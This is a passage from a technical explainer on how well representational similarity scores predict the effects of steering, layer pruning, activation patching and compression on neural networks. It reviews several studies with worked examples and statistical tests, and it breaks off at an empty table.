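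A stricter test used changes that leave the outputs exactly the same. One change rescaled hidden units and compensated in the next layer, another duplicated units and halved their outgoing weights, and a third added units that the next layer ignores. All three made the network more sensitive to noise in its weights but not to noise in its inputs. Duplication did the least harm, because the noise partly averages out between copies. A fourth change, to weights for input directions that never occur in the training images, made the network more sensitive to noise in its inputs but not to noise in its weights. These results match the linear theory.

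The elephants show what is possible rather than what training usually produces, because the digit network had a task-specific representation until the researchers altered it. A transformer's residual stream is also more constrained than a linear network's hidden layer, because RMSNorm generally rules out every choice of Q except rotations, which preserve distances. But a transformer's activations can still vary along directions that don't affect later layers.

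### An apparent contradiction

Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, prove that representational similarity guarantees functional similarity. This does not contradict the points above, because they define both terms by information. Two representations are representationally similar if neither contains information about the input that the other lacks. They are functionally similar for a task if neither contains information about the correct answer that the other lacks. Because the correct answer is a function of the input, representational similarity implies functional similarity. The converse does not hold, because two representations can contain the same information about the answer but different information about the rest of the input.

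Information can be present in a form that is hard to extract, so the paper also gives a version based on usable information, meaning what a chosen family of predictors, such as linear ones, can get out of a representation. Two representations are then similar if a map from the family turns each exactly into the other. Suppose ψ turns every activation z₁ of one network into the matching activation z₂ of another, whose readout is h₂. Then

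h₂(ψ(z₁)) = h₂(z₂)

so the first network's activations, passed through ψ, produce exactly the second network's outputs. In practice, researchers train a small layer to serve as ψ, which they call stitching.

Almudévar and Ortega tested the theory with 12,459 comparisons between layers of 58 image classifiers, none of them transformers. They measured representational similarity as the share of variance in one representation that a fitted map could reconstruct from the other. They measured functional similarity as the stitched network's accuracy divided by the original network's accuracy. As representational similarity approached 1, the probability that the accuracy ratio exceeded 0.95 also approached 1. High accuracy ratios were also common at low representational similarity, as the theory allows.

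The guarantee holds only when the similarity is perfect. In the example with four activations, setting the first coordinate to zero removes all information about the answer, but a linear map can still reconstruct 99.99% of the original variance. The experiments probably gave better results than this example because much of the variance in a classifier's activations tends to distinguish the classes.

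### New decoder or frozen readout

The map ψ explains why the two papers do not conflict. It adapts the new activations to the old readout, which amounts to training a new decoder. When an intervention reverses the first coordinate of the four activations, ψ can simply reverse it back. The frozen readout has no such map in front of it. The table compares both for several interventions:

| Intervention | Size of cosine similarity | Accuracy with frozen readout | Accuracy with best new decoder |
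|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse the first coordinate | 0.9998 | 0% | 100% |
| Set the first coordinate to zero | 0.99995 | 50% | 50% |
| Swap the two coordinates | 0.02 | 50% | 100% |
| Set the second coordinate to zero | 0.01 | 100% | 100% |

Almudévar and Ortega's theorem concerns the last column. Reversing or swapping coordinates loses no information, so a new decoder recovers every answer. Braun and colleagues use "function" for the outputs a network actually produces. In their analysis, when a network's representation changes, W₂ changes to match, so the function stays the same. They also fitted a separate linear decoder to the hidden activations and then let the network's weights drift among optimal solutions. The decoder's error soon rose, although the network's outputs on the task stayed the same.

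Steering, removing a direction and activation patching all leave the later weights unchanged, so their effect on behaviour depends on how those weights process the edited activations. If a probe trained on the edited activations finds the correct answer every time, the information is still there, but the model may no longer be able to give the answer.

Fine-tuning can change the representation and the later layers together. To separate the two changes, a researcher can insert the fine-tuned model's layer-13 activations into the original model and measure the accuracy of the answers its later layers produce. If accuracy is high in the fine-tuned model but low in this combination, the later layers have adapted to the new representation.

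Klabunde and colleagues conclude that representational and functional scores cannot generally be expected to correlate. However, they say that if two networks' outputs clearly differ, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the difference comes only from the final classification layer. This exception doesn't apply when the readout is frozen, but the representations may still differ very little, with a similarity score as high as 0.9998 out of 1.

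### Activations outside the natural range

Training fits the later layers to natural activations, the ones that real inputs produce. An intervention can create activations that no input would, and the later layers may respond to them in unfamiliar ways. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found that three common methods each produced activations further from the natural ones than a comparable set of natural activations was. One method adds the difference between two average activations, much as steering does. Another replaces an activation with its reconstruction by a sparse autoencoder, a model that expresses activations as combinations of a few learned features. The third, distributed alignment search, learns which part of an activation to swap between inputs to produce a chosen change in the answer.

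Such a shift can be harmless. The edit from (1, 0) to (1, 10) may produce an activation unlike any natural one, but a readout that uses only the sign of the first coordinate gives the same answer. Grant and colleagues also constructed a small network in which the shift does matter. It has three ReLU units, and for an activation (a, b, c, d) they compute

unit 1 = ReLU(0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d - 0.5)
unit 2 = ReLU(b - 0.5)
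unit 3 = ReLU(a + b - c - d)

The network answers "A" if the units add up to more than zero and "B" otherwise. Each class has two natural activations. The intervention adds the average for A minus the average for B, (0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5), to both B activations:

| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Second A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
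| First B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Second B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| First B after the edit: (0.5, 0.5, 1, -0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Second B after the edit: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

Both edits produce the intended answer. In the first, the answer comes entirely from unit 3, which is inactive for every natural input, while in the second it comes from unit 1, which also responds to natural A inputs. A researcher who looked only at the answers would conclude that both edits had worked through the network's usual mechanism.

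Distance from the natural activations does not distinguish the two edited activations either, because both are exactly 0.87 from the nearest natural one. Their before-and-after cosines are also similar, at 0.76 and 0.80.

An unnatural activation can also have effects that a test misses. An extended version of the network has a third answer, C, whose score rises with a value v supplied by the context. For natural activations, v must exceed a threshold of at least 1.25 before the network answers C. After the edit to the first B activation, the threshold is only 0.75. Tests with v below 0.75 would not detect this change.

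Grant and colleagues propose training distributed alignment search with a penalty for edited activations that differ from natural ones in distance and cosine. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty reduced this difference without lowering the method's accuracy. They caution that reducing the difference lowers the risk of activating silent units but does not remove it.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether distance from natural activations can identify the harmful cases in language models. They used four models with up to 7 billion parameters and two tasks, choosing between "is" and "are" and choosing between "he" and "she". In each model they planted hidden pathways that were inactive on every test prompt but could respond to edited activations. Switching these pathways off showed which successful interventions depended on them.

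Liu and Chen scored each distance measure by the probability that a success through a planted pathway lay further from natural activations than a genuine success, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The distance to the nearest natural activation never scored above 0.62 on either task. On the pronoun task it scored between 0.21 and 0.46, so successes through a planted pathway were often closer to natural activations than genuine successes were. They did not test the before-and-after cosine, but it too uses only the activation at the point of intervention, not the response of later layers.

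A test on the later layers worked better. It held each unit within the range it takes for natural prompts with the same answer, and measured how much of the model's preference for that answer disappeared. On the same scale, it scored between 0.82 and 1.00 when a pathway pushed individual units out of their natural range. When every unit stayed within its range and only their combination was unusual, the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models.

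The planted pathways do not show how often such problems arise in ordinary models. In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions with standard methods depended on units outside their natural range. The exception was a version of distributed alignment search that the researchers barred from using the main directions of variation. When they excluded only a few directions in Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of the method's successes on the "is" or "are" task depended on such units. The low figure for standard methods is reassuring about single units, but checking for units outside their natural range can miss unusual combinations. When Liu and Chen planted pathways that relied on such combinations, the check caught at most 2.6% of the successes that depended on those pathways.

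## How well similarity scores predict the effects of interventions

The activations (0.1, 10) and (-0.1, 10) have a cosine similarity of 0.9998 and can still lead to opposite answers. This example is constructed, so it doesn't show how often similarity scores are misleading in trained networks. To find out, researchers compute a similarity score for each of many interventions, measure how each one changes the network's answers, and correlate the scores with the changes. They have done this for layer deletion, steering, and comparisons between whole networks.

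### How a cosine became a pruning score

Pruning makes a language model smaller and faster by deleting parts of it. Early methods deleted the parts with the smallest weights, which worked poorly for whole layers. Later methods ranked layers by how much each one changes the vector passing through it, measured as one minus the cosine between the layer's input and output. If a layer's output equaled its input, its score would be 0 and deleting it would change nothing. These methods assume that deleting a layer with a score near 0 will change little.

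Researchers have also used this score to draw conclusions about how models work. He et al. (2024) plotted it for every layer on several datasets, found nearly the same pattern each time, and concluded that some layers matter little whatever the task. Gromov et al. used it to choose which blocks of neighbouring layers to delete from Llama 2 70B. Accuracy held up at first on MMLU but fell immediately on reasoning tests, so they inferred that reasoning depends on the deeper layers. Both conclusions depend on the score tracking what a layer contributes, which Hinostroza et al. tested.

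### A small change that later layers amplify

Hinostroza and colleagues first proved that the assumption can fail completely. For any set of distinct labelled examples and any positive number ε, however small, they construct a transformer that answers every example correctly. One of its layers has a score of exactly ε, and all the others have higher scores. Deleting the lowest-scoring layer makes every answer wrong.

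For example, in a version with three coordinates, the network answers "yes" if the first coordinate ends up larger than the second, and "no" otherwise. The correct answer is "yes".

| Step | Stream with all layers | Layer's score | Stream without layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 1, 0) | | (0, 1, 0) |
| Layer 1 adds 10 to the third coordinate | (0, 1, 10) | 0.90 | (0, 1, 10) |
| Layer 2 adds 1 to the first coordinate | (1, 1, 10) | 0.005 | (0, 1, 10) |
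| Layer 3 adds ten times the first coordinate to itself and subtracts 10 from the third | (11, 1, 0) | 0.89 | (0, 1, 0) |
| Answer | Yes | | No |

Layer 2 makes a slight change that layer 3 amplifies, which Hinostroza and colleagues call a snowball effect. Layers 1 and 3 get high scores because they greatly change the third coordinate, which never affects the answer. Replacing 10 with 100 throughout lowers layer 2's score to 0.00005, but the answer still depends on that layer. The example leaves out normalisation, though the researchers argue that their construction can accommodate it. They also think that both the amplification and the large, irrelevant changes can arise in trained models, because much of what a model computes about a text is irrelevant to any one task.

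### Three models, ten tasks and 28 layers

Hinostroza and colleagues deleted one layer at a time from Pythia, Mistral and OLMo, three language models with 32 layers each. They left out the first two and last two layers, which are obviously important, and tested the other 28 on ten datasets, including web text, code, mathematics and several multiple-choice tests.

They measured a layer's relevance by the share of the model's advantage over guessing that disappears without it:

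relevance = 1 - (accuracy without the layer - chance)/(accuracy with it - chance)

Accuracy below chance counts as chance. If a model scores 65% on four-option questions and 45% without one of its layers, its advantage over the 25% expected from guessing has halved, so that layer's relevance is 0.5. A layer has negative relevance if the model does better without it.

The correlation between the cosine score and the change in accuracy was -0.46 in Pythia, -0.23 in Mistral and -0.15 in OLMo. The negative sign means that deleting layers with higher scores tended to reduce accuracy more, as expected. But if these are Pearson correlations, a straight line through the data would account for only 21%, 5% and 2% of the variance.

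The cosine score fails most clearly on OLMo's layer 16. The layer has a low score, but deleting it lowered accuracy by 66% on average across the ten datasets, and to chance level on ARC-Challenge, a test of science questions. The 66% presumably refers to the advantage over guessing, because a model cannot lose that much raw accuracy on the several tests that have only two options.

Hinostroza and colleagues also ranked the 28 layers by cosine score and by actual damage, for each model and dataset. The two ranks differed in 93.8% of the 840 cases. Random rankings would differ in 96.4%, because they put one of the 28 layers in the right place on average. The cosine score therefore got about 52 ranks exactly right, compared with 30 expected by chance. Exact agreement is also a strict standard. A ranking that swapped ranks 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on would get every rank wrong, yet its Spearman's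 rho with the true ranking would be 0.992.

The researchers therefore also counted only substantial errors, which made up 53.6% of cases. This figure depends on their threshold for a substantial error. A random ranking would be more than three places off in 76.5% of cases and more than seven places off in 53.6%. The correlations are easier to interpret and suggest a real but weak relationship in two of the three models.

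The correlation may be weak partly because the test put cosine at a disadvantage. The test left out the four outer layers, which removed cases that cosine would probably have predicted correctly. The cosine scores also average over every token of long texts, while accuracy on the web text, code and mathematics datasets depends only on the last token of each example. For the multiple-choice tests, cosine and accuracy were measured on differently worded prompts.

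Cosine similarity scores cannot fully predict the effect of deleting a layer, because that effect varies by task. Deleting OLMo's layer 14 reduced accuracy by about 41% on mathematics and 1% on code. Deleting Mistral's layer 23 raised accuracy by about 25% on mathematics and reduced it by 6% on code. The cosine scores were nearly the same on every dataset, so they could not have predicted both results. This stability turned out to be a property of the score, although He et al. had interpreted it as evidence that layers matter equally for all tasks.

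Gromov and colleagues' conclusion about reasoning also depended on the measure used to choose layers. When Hinostroza and colleagues used accuracy to choose which layers of Llama 3 8B to delete, the model kept over 75% accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, after losing 22% of its layers. Part of this improvement came from re-scoring the layers after each deletion, which also made the decline less abrupt when layers were chosen by cosine scores.

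### Why cosine is still useful for pruning

The cosine score requires no correct answers and little compute, whereas measuring relevance by accuracy requires a separate run for each layer. For deleting a quarter of Llama 3 8B, the accuracy method took 4.6 hours on average, while the cosine score took under nine minutes.

The cosine score also does well when nobody knows what the pruned model will be used for. Hinostroza and colleagues scored the layers of Llama 3 8B using a set of texts or questions (the calibration data), deleted a quarter of the model, and averaged its accuracy over eight tests.

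| How they chose the layers | Calibration data | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No pruning | | 70.0% |
| Cosine score | Mixture from all eight tests | 60.1% |
| Accuracy | Mixture from all eight tests | 65.0% |
| Accuracy | ARC-Easy, one of the eight | 63.2% |
| Accuracy | C4, a collection of web text | 50.2% |

Models pruned by cosine similarity scored about 60% whatever the calibration data, while those pruned by accuracy scored between 50% and 65%. The best result used training questions from the same eight tests, so it does not show how the model would do on other kinds of tests. Calibrating on web text is closer to that situation, and there pruning by cosine scored ten points higher. If the task is known in advance, pruning by accuracy is clearly better. Pruning separately for each test gave an average of 67.5%, against 59.5% for cosine. The researchers chose layers using training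 questions and tested on new ones, so this advantage does not come from choosing layers on the test questions themselves.

The accuracy measure also reflects how layers depend on one another. Hinostroza and colleagues deleted eight layers of Mistral using accuracy scores measured only once, and the model got 22% on mathematics. When they measured again after each deletion, they chose different layers and the model got 44%. Cosine scores hardly change after a deletion, so measuring them again leads to nearly the same model.

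Fine-tuning after pruning can make the choice of score almost irrelevant. After a quarter of the layers were removed and the models were briefly fine-tuned, those pruned using accuracy and cosine similarity scored 60.5% and 59.6% of the way from guessing to a perfect score. Random deletion was also competitive. With half the layers removed, the figures were 42.2% for accuracy, 31.2% for cosine similarity and 20.5% for random deletion. Cosine similarity was therefore useful for choosing which layers to delete, but it made a difference only when pruning was severe.

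### Agreement among steering examples

A steering vector is an average of activation differences, which may point in similar directions or scatter widely. Researchers can measure this agreement with cosine similarity before they steer the model. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested whether it predicts how well the vector works. They steered Llama 2 7B Chat at layer 13, as in the corrigibility experiment, on 36 sets of two-option questions about different behaviours and attitudes. They built each vector from 250 questions and tested it on 500 others.

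The effect of steering on each test question was measured by how much it widened the gap between the score of the answer showing the behaviour and the score of the other answer. Steering widened this gap on average, but moved it in the wrong direction for about a third of questions, a share that ranged from 3% to 50% across the datasets. At 50%, a researcher could not predict the direction of the effect on a given question better than chance.

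The researchers measured agreement as the average cosine similarity between each activation difference and the steering vector. Datasets with higher agreement had larger steering effects and fewer questions where steering had the opposite of the intended effect. Braun's thesis examined the same 36 datasets in more depth and found statistically significant Spearman correlations between agreement and both outcomes.

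How well the two kinds of answer separate along the steering direction also predicted steering success. The discriminability index d' measures this separation as the distance between the two average positions divided by the typical spread around them. With averages at 1 and -1, a spread of 0.5 gives a d' of 4 and hardly any overlap, while a spread of 2 gives a d' of 1 and a lot of overlap. Braun also projected the activations onto directions that linear classifiers had learned, and found little or no overlap even for the behaviours that were hard to steer. But a linear classifier can almost always separate 1,000 activations in 4,096 dimensions, whatever the labels, and Braun used the same activations to train and to measure, so this result is not evidence that the model represents those behaviours cleanly.

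Agreement might predict the size of the effect for a simpler reason. Differences that point in different directions partly cancel when averaged, which makes the steering vector shorter. The average of 250 differences of length 1 has a length of 0.32 if their pairwise cosine is 0.1, and 0.71 if it is 0.5. Most of the experiments used a multiplier of 1, so they added longer vectors for datasets with high agreement. The individual differences also tended to be longer in the more steerable datasets. Rescaling all steering vectors to the same length would separate the effect of agreement from the effect of vector length.

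The share of questions that shift in the wrong direction is better evidence. If the effect is roughly proportional to the vector's length, doubling the length doubles every shift but does not reverse any of them. A longer vector alone would therefore not explain why fewer questions shift in the wrong direction.

### When higher agreement does not help

Steering worked better for behaviours with higher agreement, but raising the agreement did not make steering work better. Braun built vectors for the same behaviours from seven prompt formats, which differed in whether they contained an instruction, five worked examples, or the answer. Instructions and examples increased the agreement. In some formats, a vector built from only ten pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the vector from the full data for most behaviours. But no format produced clearly better steering than the others.

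One plausible explanation is that an instruction repeated in every prompt adds the same component to every difference. This raises the cosines whether or not the component affects the model's answers to test questions. Researchers can therefore use agreement to compare behaviours within one format, but not to choose between formats.

The cosine between two finished steering vectors also poorly predicted whether they worked equally well. Vectors built from the same questions in different formats had cosines between 0.07 and 0.86, but similar average effects. The formats also mostly succeeded and failed on the same behaviours, with correlations that often exceeded 0.8. On individual questions, the correlations were much more mixed and some were negative, so vectors with similar average effects can still affect particular inputs differently.

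All these results come from one model and may not hold for others. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested other steering methods and found that their effects can vary between models. One of these methods, DoLa, picks the earlier layer whose implied next-token probabilities differ most from the final ones, and uses the contrast to adjust the output. It therefore uses a dissimilarity score to choose where to intervene. On a test of truthfulness, DoLa raised the accuracy of Llama 7B from 26% to 32%. But across ten models, accuracy rose in only two, stayed the same in five and fell in three, even with the best settings for each.

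### Fifty behaviours and no correlation

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, found that the size of the difference between examples did not predict steering success. They steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, including personality traits, writing styles and impersonations of public figures. The steering vector for each behaviour was the average activation under prompts that encourage it minus the average under prompts that discourage it. GPT-4.1 graded how strongly the steered answers showed the behaviour.

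The separation between positive and negative examples had a Pearson correlation of -0.045 with these grades and a Spearman correlation of -0.122, neither significantly different from zero. With 50 behaviours, the 95% confidence interval for the Pearson correlation runs from about -0.32 to 0.24, which rules out a strong positive relationship but not a weak one.

The researchers first describe separation as the difference between average activations, but later as a difference in how strongly the training examples showed the trait, so it is less clear which of these they correlated. The grades also measure how much of the behaviour was present after steering, not how much steering added, so a useless vector can get a high grade if the model shows the behaviour without steering.

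The kind of behaviour was more informative. Steering towards personality traits received an average grade of 90.8, compared with 87.9 for asking the model to adopt the trait. For public figures, steering received 51.4 and asking received 89.1. Bas and Novak suggest that steering can strengthen a tendency the model already has, but cannot easily supply the knowledge needed to imitate a public figure such as Marie Curie.

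If separation does mean the difference between average activations, there is good reason to expect it to predict less than agreement does. Suppose one behaviour has the activation differences (3, 1) and (3, -1), and another has (3, 9) and (3, -9). Both pairs average to (3, 0), so the two behaviours have the same steering vector, of length 3. The cosine between each difference and the average is 0.95 for the first behaviour but only 0.32 for the second. If the change each input needs lies along its own difference, the steering vector provides most of that change for the first behaviour and little of it for the second.

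More data can make the vector shorter but better. If the differences have length 1 and a pairwise cosine of 0.1, increasing the number of examples from 10 to 200 reduces the average's length from 0.44 to 0.32. Its expected cosine with the direction that the examples share rises from about 0.73 to 0.98. This matches Bas and Novak's observation that separation shrank and steering improved as they added examples.

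But none of these studies tested agreement against size on the same behaviours. They used different models, prompts and measures of success, and in Braun's data longer differences did go with better steering. The contrast between the studies is therefore consistent with the explanation but doesn't prove it.

### Sensitivity and specificity

Researchers have built benchmarks to evaluate measures of similarity between whole representations. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) evaluates measures by whether they respond to changes that affect behaviour (sensitivity) and not to changes that leave it unaffected (specificity).

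The main comparison was between centred kernel alignment (CKA) and two other measures. Orthogonal Procrustes is the distance that remains after rotating one representation as close as possible to the other. Projection-weighted canonical correlation analysis (PWCCA) finds directions along which two representations correlate and averages those correlations, giving more weight to directions that account for more of the representation. Neither plain cosine similarity nor representational similarity analysis was tested.

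Researchers tested the sensitivity of similarity measures by deleting principal directions from BERT's last-layer representations, starting with those that explained the least variance. They trained a probe to classify movie reviews from what remained. They also recorded the point at which each measure's distance between the original and reduced representations first exceeded its distance between networks that differed only in random initialization.

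| Measure | Directions deleted by then | Probe accuracy by then, from 80% |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the probe had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing before CKA showed an unusual change. PWCCA, in contrast, was too sensitive to random initialization. When two networks differed only in their initialization, PWCCA measured layer 7 of the first network as further from layer 7 of the second than from any other layer of the first network.

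Ding and colleagues then computed Spearman's rho between each measure and the difference in accuracy. They compared every representation with the most accurate one in its set, so all the differences were losses. Otherwise, a symmetric measure would have given improvements and losses the same score.

| What varied between representations | Accuracy measured | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
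| Layer and pretraining seed | Probe, movie reviews | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Deleted directions and pretraining seed | Probe, movie reviews | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Model's own answers, misleading sentences | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Model's own answers, antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Model's own answers, numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

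The third row is encouraging because similarities computed on ordinary sentences still partly predicted how the models would handle sentences designed to mislead them. The last two rows are discouraging, as is a test with image classifiers trained from different seeds, where the correlations with accuracy on distorted images were 0.06 for Procrustes and 0.04 for CKA.

### A benchmark of 24 measures

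*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) extended this approach to 24 measures, 14 network architectures and seven datasets of images, text and graphs. The measures include representational similarity analysis and several measures related to cosine similarity. For example, aligned cosine similarity rotates one representation onto the other before comparing vectors. Other measures compare which inputs are neighbours, or how those neighbours rank by distance.

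Two of the six tests in the ReSi benchmark concern behaviour. For each architecture and dataset, the researchers trained ten networks that differed only in their random seed, which gives 45 pairs. *From Layers to Networks* (2026), which uses ReSi, explains that the benchmark compares last hidden layers because these feed directly into the classifier. A measure's score is the Spearman correlation, across pairs, between its values and the difference in the networks' behaviour.

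The benchmark defines that difference in several ways, which can give different results. Two networks that each get 80 of 100 questions right have the same accuracy, but if they fail on entirely different questions, they disagree on 40. Counting disagreements ignores how confident the networks are. Two networks that give "yes" probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 disagree, although the probabilities are almost the same, while two that give it 0.99 and 0.55 agree, although their probabilities differ much more. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares the whole probability distributions, is 0.007 bits for the first pair and 0.24 bits for the second.

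Klabunde and colleagues' survey summarises several earlier comparisons of this kind, which ranked the measures differently. In one, Procrustes and CKA correlated with behaviour better than measures based on canonical correlation did. Ding and colleagues, however, had found that CKA did worse in some tests than PWCCA, which is based on canonical correlation. In another comparison, GULP did better than both CKA and the measures based on canonical correlation.

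The survey also describes an experiment in which researchers altered the representations in several layers of a network until the CKA scores between them matched a pattern chosen in advance. The network's behaviour hardly changed. A correlation between CKA scores and behaviour in ordinarily trained networks therefore may not hold for networks modified to change the score.

### What separates the successes from the failures

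Correlations are higher in some tests than in others partly because the networks being compared differ more. Representations from different layers vary far more than representations from the same layer after training with different seeds. Suppose a measure has a correlation of 0.9 with behaviour over a wide range of similarity scores, with the same scatter around the trend throughout. Among networks whose scores vary only a fifth as much, the correlation falls to 0.38, and among those that vary a tenth as much, to 0.20. The same measure could therefore produce both the highest and lowest correlations in Ding and colleagues' table without becoming less accurate. The lower correlation is the relevant one for a researcher comparing two mild interventions.

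The outcomes also differ. The highest correlations in that table are with the accuracy of a probe trained afresh on each representation. The lower ones are with the model's own answers, which also depend on later layers. Almudévar and Ortega's favourable results also relied on a map fitted between networks, whereas a frozen readout is not refitted. Their results held even when the map was restricted to rotations.

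Agreement among steering examples measures whether many inputs need the same change, rather than how far the intervention moves an activation. This is relevant to steering because a steering vector makes the same change to every input. The layer score has no such connection to the damage caused by deleting a layer. It measures how much the layer alters its input, but the damage depends on what later layers would have done with that alteration.

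Measuring later in the network does not necessarily solve this. Hinostroza and colleagues chose which layers to remove by the cosine between the model's final outputs with and without each layer, which includes the response of the later layers. With the mixed calibration data, the pruned model averaged 56.2%, below the 60.1% from the simple layer score. The final output covers every token in the vocabulary, but a multiple-choice answer depends on only a few of them.

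## Reading similarity scores together with accuracy

A similarity score that fails to predict a change in accuracy is not always wrong, because accuracy also fails to reflect some real changes.

Accuracy has a floor and a ceiling. A model that guesses on a four-option test gets about 25% right, and an intervention that damages it further can hardly lower that score. A model that gets 490 of 500 questions right can improve by at most ten questions.

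Accuracy also doesn't measure how much probability a model assigns to its answer. If steering lowers the probability of the correct answer from 0.99 to 0.55 on every two-option question, the two options become almost equally likely, but accuracy is still 100%.

Finally, accuracy can stay the same while many answers change, because gains and losses cancel. Suppose a model gets 400 of 500 questions right, and an intervention turns 40 right answers wrong and 40 wrong answers right. Accuracy stays at 80%, although 16% of the answers changed. This could happen if a steering vector pushed the model towards the letter A, since the model would gain questions whose correct answer is A and lose others. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026), which steers models' decisions in simple games, warns that large doses can push a model towards a letter in this way. If the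 experiment balances which option each letter stands for, the shifts cancel and the intervention appears to do nothing.

### How often answers flip

In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) counted "flips", answers that changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right after they compressed a language model. Six ways of storing a model's numbers with fewer bits changed accuracy by at most about 2 percentage points on seven tests, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped. When the researchers deleted the last layers of Llama 2 13B one by one, flips rose almost linearly even while accuracy barely changed.

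Gains match losses even though only one of the three options a wrong answer could change to is right. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the gap in probability between the model's first and second choices. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, this gap averaged 0.76 when the answer was right and 0.43 when it was wrong, so wrong answers were easier to change. One 4-bit method changed 5.0% of the model's right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones. At those rates, a model that starts with 600 right answers and 400 wrong ones loses 30 right answers and changes 53 wrong ones. If 40% of the 53 become right, the model gains 21, so 51 questions flip between right and wrong but accuracy falls by only 0.9 points.

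Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, collected 1,707 published comparisons between a compressed model and its original. The median share of flipped questions was about five times the median change in accuracy. In 128 of the 145 comparisons where the two accuracies were identical, the models got different questions right.

Flips need a baseline too, because an unmodified model can answer a question differently on a second run. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) point out in *When LLMs get significantly worse* that rounding errors, which depend on the hardware, the software and how many texts a computer processes at once, produce flips without any intervention. *Beyond the Mean* (2026), which compares successive versions of language models, found that single runs missed 42% of the questions where performance had reliably changed and wrongly flagged 25% of those where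 it had not. A researcher should therefore first run the unmodified model twice and count the flips between the runs.

### The paired test

To test whether accuracy really fell, a researcher needs only the questions that flipped. If an intervention is as likely to help as to harm, each flip is a coin toss. With b questions lost and c gained, the test statistic is

z = (b - c)/√(b + c)

Suppose that, on a 500-question test, an intervention makes the model miss 50 questions it previously got right and get right 30 it previously missed. Accuracy falls from 80% to 76%. In McNemar's test, published in 1947, z is (50 − 30)/√(50 + 30) = 2.24. If losses and gains were equally likely, the exact chance of at least 50 losses among these 80 questions would be 0.0165. The two-sided value, which applies if the researcher would also have reported a gain, is 0.033.

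Treating the two accuracies as coming from separate sets of questions gives a z of only 1.53, because the calculation then includes variation in question difficulty that affects both runs alike. Pairing the results by question lets researchers detect much smaller changes. Kübler and colleagues found a drop of 0.79 points over several tests combined in a compressed Llama 3.1 8B, with a p-value of 0.00002.

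The same fall in accuracy can also be weaker evidence of harm. If the intervention turns 150 correct answers wrong and 130 wrong answers correct, accuracy again falls by 4 points, but z is 1.20. It is less certain that this intervention does net harm, even though it changed far more answers.

A test that finds no significant fall does not establish that accuracy stayed the same. With 40 losses and 40 gains, the 90% confidence interval for the change runs from -2.9 to 2.9 points. Singh recommends choosing a tolerance m in advance and claiming equivalence only if the whole interval lies within it. If a share f of the questions flips and the true change is zero, an 80% chance of passing requires about

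n = 8.56f/m²

questions. For f = 0.16 and a tolerance of 2 points, that is about 3,420. Singh's formula has 6.18 in place of 8.56, which gives only about a 60% chance of passing, because the interval can extend beyond the tolerance at either end. With only 50 questions, as in the Llama steering experiment, the interval would extend more than 9 points either way.

### Answer margins and output distance

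The answer margin gives some of the information that similarity scores and accuracy leave out. It is the model's score for the correct answer minus its highest score for any other answer. The model is right when the margin is positive, and the margin's size measures how far the model is from changing its answer. With two options, the margin is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. If the probability of the correct answer falls from 0.99 to 0.55, the margin falls from 4.6 to 0.2, but accuracy does not change.

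Changes in the margins can also partly cancel when averaged across questions, as they did in the steering experiment by Braun and colleagues, so researchers should look at the margin for each question.

Output distance compares the whole set of probabilities and can be computed without knowing the correct answers. One measure, total variation, is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. For the fall from 0.99 to 0.55, it is 0.44. As with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the preferred answer can stay the same when the distance is large and change when it is small, so output distance needs to be read together with the margin.

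Over many predictions, the two kinds of case can balance out. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, measured 802 compressed or otherwise disturbed copies of 19 models. The share of positions where the most probable token changed was typically 1.05 times the average total variation, and between 0.89 and 1.29 times in 95% of cases. So when the average total variation is 0.10, the most probable token has typically changed at roughly one position in ten.

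Many papers instead report the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log ratio of the original to the new probabilities, weighted by the original probabilities. For small disturbances, margins move in proportion to the disturbance, but KL divergence grows with its square. A KL divergence a hundred times as large therefore corresponds to only about ten times as many changed tokens. The number of changes at a given divergence also varied fourfold between models and texts, so KL values from different papers are hard to compare.

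Felicio's ratio may not hold for steering, because compression raises margins about as often as it lowers them, whereas a steering vector is meant to push them in one direction. If steering consistently pushes margins away from zero, total variation could be large while few answers change.

### Four combinations of similarity and accuracy

A similarity score is high or low only relative to the reference points described earlier, such as random interventions of the same dose and the noise ceiling. Accuracy counts as changed if the paired test detects a change, and as unchanged only if the interval for the difference fits within a stated tolerance. If the interval includes zero but extends beyond the tolerance, the result is inconclusive and the researcher needs more test questions.

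| Similarity | Accuracy | Rival explanations | Check that separates them | Strongest claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
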